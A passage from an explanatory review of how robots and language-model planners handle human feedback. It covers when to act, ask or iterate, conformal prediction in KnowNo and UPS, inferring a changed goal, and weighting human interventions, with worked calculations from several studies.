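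The 192 GPU-hours do not include earlier work. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL, and laboratories around the world had recorded the demonstrations. At half a minute each, a million demonstrations would take more than 8,000 hours to record.

### Do single-step methods avoid the cost?

ROSETTA needs no robot videos or reward model, so its users avoid the collection, labelling and training costs in the table. But it also depends on offline training, because it uses gpt-4o and o1-mini. OpenAI trained these models at its own expense, and users pay a share of that through the price of each query. Both approaches spread a large one-off cost over many users.

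ROSETTA avoids training a model specifically to judge robots, but it needs a simulator. For a household without a simulation of its kitchen, a camera and a released reward model might be cheaper, even though that model cost more to develop.

Reward code is also much faster to evaluate during training. ROSETTA trains one ball-pushing policy for 20 million steps. If it called Wu and colleagues' progress model every ten steps instead of running reward code, it would make two million calls, and scoring would take 200 hours if the calls ran one at a time. Scoring for three policies would take 25 days.

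## When to act at once, when to ask and when to iterate

A new reward or plan only helps if the robot has understood what the person wants. When the robot isn't sure, it can act on its best guess, ask a question, or try something and let the person correct the result. The best choice depends on how often first guesses are right, how well the robot recovers from wrong ones, and how serious a mistake would be.

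### First attempts and recovery

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) measured both first guesses and recovery from wrong ones. In the study, 35 people who were not researchers or engineers taught robots by typing messages. As in Yu and colleagues' *Language to Rewards*, a language model wrote reward code for a planner, but here it could also put several rewards in sequence, so that a robot could, for example, lift an apple to a height of 25 cm and then pass it to the other hand.

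The study covered 78 tasks and five kinds of robot, mostly in simulation: a robot dog, a mobile robot with one arm, two two-armed robots, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. In each session, a person taught one assigned task. They watched each attempt and typed a response, for up to seven rounds, and marked the session as a success or a failure. Liang and colleagues define teachability as the average number of messages a person needs before the robot succeeds, so a lower number is better.

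They trained two versions of Google's PaLM 2-S model further on 299 successful sessions. LMPC-Skip learned to predict the final, correct code directly from the conversation so far. LMPC-Rollouts learned to predict the whole rest of the conversation, including the person's future messages. After each message from the person, LMPC-Rollouts generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and outputs the first piece of code from it. The method is named after model predictive control, which it applies to a conversation.

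The researchers then tested the models on 27 tasks that were not in the training data, with people who didn't know which model they were talking to. They also tested a version of PaLM 2-S that retrieved similar past sessions and added them to its prompt.

| Success rate on unseen tasks (%) | First turn | Later turns | Overall | Recovery after a failed first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 17.5 | 21.9 | 39.4 | 27 |
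| PaLM 2-S with retrieval | 27.9 | 24.0 | 51.9 | 33 |
| LMPC-Skip | 41.7 | 17.8 | 59.4 | 31 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 | 48 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Skip failed on the first turn in 58.3% of sessions and later succeeded in 17.8% of all sessions, so it recovered from about 31% of its first-turn failures (17.8 / 58.3). Rollouts recovered from 48%. Skip was better at getting a task right the first time, but after a mistake it recovered only slightly more often than the original model.

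Skip's remaining sessions may have been harder, because Skip had already succeeded in more of the easy ones. Suppose that the extra 6.9% of sessions in which Rollouts failed at first were all easy, and that Rollouts recovered in every one. Without them, Rollouts would have recovered in 24.6 / 58.3, or 42%, of the sessions in which it failed at first, which is still well above Skip's 31%.

The median task had four sessions per model, which suggests roughly 100 sessions per model on the unseen tasks. With so few, the seven-point differences in first-turn and overall success could easily be due to chance, though the difference in recovery is less likely to be. On the training tasks, the recovery difference was smaller (33% for Skip and 37% for Rollouts), and Skip had the higher overall success rate, 56.0% to 51.9%.

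Liang and colleagues suggest using Skip for the first instruction and Rollouts for the feedback that follows. If Rollouts still recovered in 48% of the sessions where Skip had failed, the pair would succeed in about 70% of sessions. If it recovered in only 42%, the pair would succeed in 66%, which is no more often than Rollouts alone, but more of the successes would come on the first turn.

Across eight tasks on real robots, with four or five sessions per task, PaLM 2-S had an average success rate of 53.8% and Rollouts had 75%. Successful sessions took 2.9 turns on average with either model. Rollouts did better at hopping, trotting and pushing a can, and the two models had the same success rate on each of the other five tasks. The researchers did not test Skip on real robots, so the evidence for a tradeoff between first-turn success and recovery comes only from simulation.

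These results support measuring first-turn success and recovery separately, since training for one doesn't necessarily improve the other. But they provide little evidence about changing goals, because each person taught one assigned task throughout a session.

If the person changes their mind, the new request is in effect another first turn, which may favour a model like Skip. Rollouts plans by predicting conversations, and it learned to do so from sessions in which nobody changed the goal, so its predicted conversations would tend to end with the old task. A test would have to change the task partway through a session, then measure first-turn success and recovery again. ROSETTA's evaluation did include new goals, and its success rate fell in the fourth round, but each preference had only one round of feedback.

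LMPC is also an early result, based on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. Newer models would probably get more tasks right the first time. They might not improve as much at recovering from a failed first attempt, because results from the two LMPC models show that first-try success can improve more than recovery.

### A change of mind or a misunderstanding

A robot often can't tell from one message whether the person has changed the goal. Suppose the cube-stacking arm is building a purple-green-grey tower when its microphone picks up "grey-purple-green". The person may want a new tower, or the robot may have misheard a remark about the old one.

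In this invented example, a person who has changed their mind gives an instruction that contradicts the old goal 90% of the time. If they haven't changed their mind, the robot still thinks it has heard a contradiction 5% of the time, through a misunderstanding. Before the message, the robot puts the chance of a change at 20%. Bayes' rule gives

P(change | contradiction) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.82

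so the person has probably changed their mind. But if the robot started with a 2% chance of a change, the same calculation gives 27%, and a misunderstanding is more likely. The message is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it multiplies the odds of a change by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The difference comes from how often this person changes their mind.

A household robot might start with the higher figure, and a factory robot that packs the same box all day might start with the lower one. A designer could estimate the figure from past sessions, but not from a dataset like ROSETTA's, because its annotators had to state a new preference after every video.

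If the person repeats the instruction, the odds rise by another factor of 18, and the 27% becomes 87%. This assumes the two misunderstandings are independent. Repetition helps if a passing lorry drowned out the first message, but adds no information if the robot always misinterprets the same word in the same way, so asking "Do you want grey at the bottom?" is better than asking the person to say it again.

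### What a question is worth

A question takes time and interrupts the person, so the robot should ask only if the expected saving is greater:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

In the example, the robot's best guess after the message is a change of mind if it started at 20%, with an 18% chance of being wrong. If it started at 2%, its best guess is to keep the old goal, with a 27% chance of being wrong. Suppose a question costs the person one minute:

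| Cost of a mistake | Ask if the chance of a mistake exceeds | Started at 20% (18% chance of a mistake) | Started at 2% (27% chance of a mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 33% | Switch to the new goal | Keep the old goal |
| 5 minutes | 20% | Switch to the new goal | Ask |
| 10 minutes | 10% | Ask | Ask |
| 12 hours | 0.14% | Ask | Ask |

The time in the last row is close to the length of a round in ROSETTA. When a round takes that long, a question is worthwhile even if the robot is almost certain, but ROSETTA's grounding model can't generate one.

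In LMPC, by contrast, a turn took a median of 56 seconds, including the time to watch the robot and type a response, and a wrong attempt in simulation breaks nothing. An attempt therefore takes about as long as asking a question and gives the person something to look at, so it makes sense to try first and then correct. This approach would be a poor choice for a real arm holding a full cup, because a wrong attempt could spill it.

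The two mistakes may also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose the robot detects the word "stop", but there is only a 27% chance that the person said it. If ignoring a real "stop" would break a cup worth 100 units and stopping unnecessarily would waste 1 unit, the expected loss is 27 units for carrying on and 0.73 for stopping. The robot should stop immediately and ask afterwards, even though the person probably didn't say "stop".

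The simple rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt. If p is the chance of a mistake before the answer and q is the chance after it, the question is worth asking only if (p − q) × the loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from asking. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that a question can distinguish well between objects in theory but be hard to answer, which leads to wrong or uncertain answers and more questions. Their system therefore chooses questions by how easy they are to answer as well as how much they would narrow down the options.

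### Asking only when the answer would change the action

Uncertainty about what the person wants doesn't always justify a question. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slower one. Overtaking is worth 10 to a passenger in a hurry and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to the hurried passenger and 8 to the cautious one. If the car assigns equal probability to both kinds of passenger, overtaking is worth 5 on average and slowing down 6, so it slows down.

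If the car asked and got a reliable answer, it would overtake for the passenger in a hurry, worth 10, and slow down for the cautious one, worth 8. The average is 9, so the question is worth 3. But if another car is blocking the next lane, the only option is to slow down. The question is then worth nothing because the answer wouldn't change what the car does, even though the car is just as uncertain about its passenger.

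Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a method on this idea. Before deployment, they train the robot on many possible preferences. During a run, it keeps a probability for each one and considers asking the person to choose between two actions. For each possible answer, it works out its new probabilities and the action it would then choose. The expected value of information is

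Σ P(answer) × max E[Q(a) | answer] − max E[Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the expected total reward after action a, and each maximum is over the available actions. If the best question is worth more than a set threshold, the robot asks it. The threshold represents the cost of disturbing the person.

This version follows the paper's written explanation. The paper's printed formula maximizes over actions separately for each possible preference and then averages, which would make the value of every question exactly zero.

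Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people in an online driving simulator. They compared it with a method that asked whenever the value of the best action was very uncertain and one that asked at random times:

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
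| Rating for asking at important points (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With the uncertainty method, most of the car's questions were repeats, probably because an answer about two actions could leave it just as uncertain in other ways. The car ended up further from people's preferred speed than when it asked at random. People rated the value-of-information method highest on all five survey questions, but its advantage over the uncertainty method was statistically significant only on the question about asking at important points.

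The researchers told participants to express consistent preferences, so the study didn't test a change of mind. The robot also gives all past answers equal weight, so it would adapt slowly if someone became more cautious halfway through a journey. A designer could model a small chance that the preference changes at each step, rather than discount old answers.

The method also assumes that people answer immediately, but a car moving at 30 m/s travels 90 metres in the three seconds a passenger might take to respond. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead which questions will be useful, so that people have more time to answer.

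### Calibrating a robot's doubts

All these rules need a realistic estimate of the chance of a mistake. Language models often express too much confidence. For example, *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate their ability to interpret vague commands.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. It doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, because it measures how far that confidence can be trusted on examples with known answers:

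1. The researchers collect 400 scenarios. In each, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, and a person marks the correct one.
3. The doubt score for each scenario is 1 minus the probability of the correct option.
4. To be right 85% of the time, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as its cutoff, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
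5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose doubt score is no higher than the cutoff. If only one option remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two, one plastic and one metal. If the model assigns 50% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities are 80% and 10%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

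The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so the correct option's score is within the cutoff at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the 85% target holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 examples they collected.

The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and compared it with Simple Set, which adds the most probable options to its list until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods would choose the correct plan equally often in simulation.

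| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its 85% target for plans and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked in two-thirds of the trials, which deliberately included many ambiguous instructions. In a multi-step task where an arm sorted toy food, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was biased towards certain answer letters, the robot still met its target in tests without hardware, but asked 86% of the time. A poor language model therefore leads to more interruptions for people rather than more wrong plans.

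The guarantee applies only if new scenarios resemble the 400 examples and people answer correctly. It's also an average over all scenarios. If one instruction in ten is a change of mind, a robot that misinterprets all of these but gets 95% of the others right would have an overall accuracy of 85.5%, just above the target. A designer who cares about such cases could collect a separate set of examples for them and calculate a separate cutoff. Labelling 400 examples at Ren and colleagues' pace takes between an hour and a half and four hours.

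A robot can sometimes resolve an ambiguity without asking a person. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a system that keeps gathering new views of the scene while it works out which object the person means. A robot might see from another angle that a cube in shadow is purple, but it can't find out this way which tower the person now wants.

### An unclear request or a missing skill

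A robot can't always carry out the plan a person chooses, although KnowNo assumes it can. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, but only 76% of tasks were completed. If the robot has no suitable skill for a new goal, asking another question wastes time.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend the approach to handle this. Their system, UPS, samples 10 possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a learned model of the world to predict how each would turn out. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then decides which descriptions to keep, with "none of the above" as an extra option:

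- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to steer the arm, and later learns from that correction.

For example, a person might tell the robot arm to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all 10 sampled movements use the right-hand hole, a vision-language model tends to approve them, since most people are right-handed. UPS first prompts the model to list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then judges the movements separately under each meaning. This accounts for the possibility that the person is left-handed and would want none of these movements.

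Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real robot arm that had to place a cup in one of two bins. They used 20 clear instructions, such as one that named the dirty bin, and 20 ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin". An earlier system that picked movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous ones, clarifying questions added another 15 points, and learning from the person's corrections added 15 more. Each 15-point gain amounts to three more successes in 20 trials.

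UPS also needed less human control. On the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps with UPS, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step, like one moment of steering, so these figures understate the effort if the person takes ten seconds to read and answer it.

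### Inferring a new goal from what the person does

People can't always answer questions, for example on a noisy building site. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that cooks with a person and looks for goal changes in that person's actions. There are 30 recipes, and the robot stores many, but not all, of the ways to make each one.

If the person has been making a salad and then picks up chocolate, their actions no longer fit a salad. The robot checks whether any set of past actions it is tracking still fits a known recipe. If none does, it concludes that the goal has changed. Otherwise, it can't be sure.

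After a change, the robot must decide which earlier actions are still useful. It first drops actions that few recipes use and keeps those that many use, such as chopping vegetables, which would suit a stew as well as a salad. Similarly, an agent given a new instruction must decide which earlier requests still apply.

The robot then helps with steps that many of the remaining recipes share. Once those steps are done, the person soon has to do something specific to the new recipe, which reveals the goal. The robot can therefore help before it knows what the person is making, without interrupting anyone. Ghose and colleagues report that their method identified the new goal quickly after a switch and shortened the task compared with three other methods.

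It relies on a complete list of possible goals and on actions that the robot can observe perfectly. It also responds only to actions, so it would detect a change of recipe later than a robot that could hear the person say "let's make a cake instead".

### How much an intervention should count

Sometimes the person takes control of the arm without waiting for a question. The learning algorithm then needs a rule for how much that intervention should affect the robot's policy. Push-based methods set this with a step size, which is usually the same in every situation. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the weight of human guidance with the situation.

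In the experiments, a real robot arm learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. When a person took over using a 3D mouse, the system stored both the person's action and the action the policy had been about to take. It later trained the policy to move towards the person's action and away from its own, with a weight β between 0 and 1 that depended on the state.

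For states where the person intervened, the target for β is

1 / (1 + exp(−A)), with A = Q(person's action) − Q(policy's current action)

where Q is the robot's own estimate of future reward. If the two actions seem equally good, the target is 0.5. If the person's action is better by 1, it rises to 0.73, and if it is worse by 1, it falls to 0.27. For states from the robot's unassisted practice, training pushes β towards zero, so that guidance from one place doesn't spread to others where nobody asked for it.

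Mo and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a task in which the arm had to press a bell from above without knocking it over:

| Version | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 2.4 s |
| Weight trained towards 0.5 wherever the person intervened | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 everywhere | 76% | 2.4 s |
| Human guidance without reinforcement learning | 34% | 7.0 s |

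In the second row, a weight trained towards 0.5 after interventions and towards zero elsewhere was enough for a 100% success rate. The comparison of Q values made the arm faster but couldn't improve its success rate. Much of the benefit over a fixed weight therefore seems to come from letting the weight fall where the robot manages on its own. The 34% in the last row shows that human guidance couldn't replace the robot's own practice.

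On harder tasks, the full method succeeded 70% of the time at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 46% and 66% for the best of the five comparison methods. Mo and colleagues then repeated the sandbag task with less precise interventions, which moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. The full method's success rate fell to 52%, while that of the closest competitor, which partly imitates the person's actions, fell to 30%. A method that treats an intervention as better than the agent's planned action depends less on the person's exact movement than one that copies the movement.

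The goal stayed the same in all these tests, and the method could respond badly if the goal changed. Suppose the person no longer wants the arm to press the bell and keeps pulling it away. The Q values come from practice with the old reward, so they are higher for pressing the bell than for the person's action. A falls below zero and β drops, so the robot would give the person's guidance less weight because they had changed their mind. To avoid this, the system would need to replace the old reward, and the Q values learned from it, before judging the new interventions.
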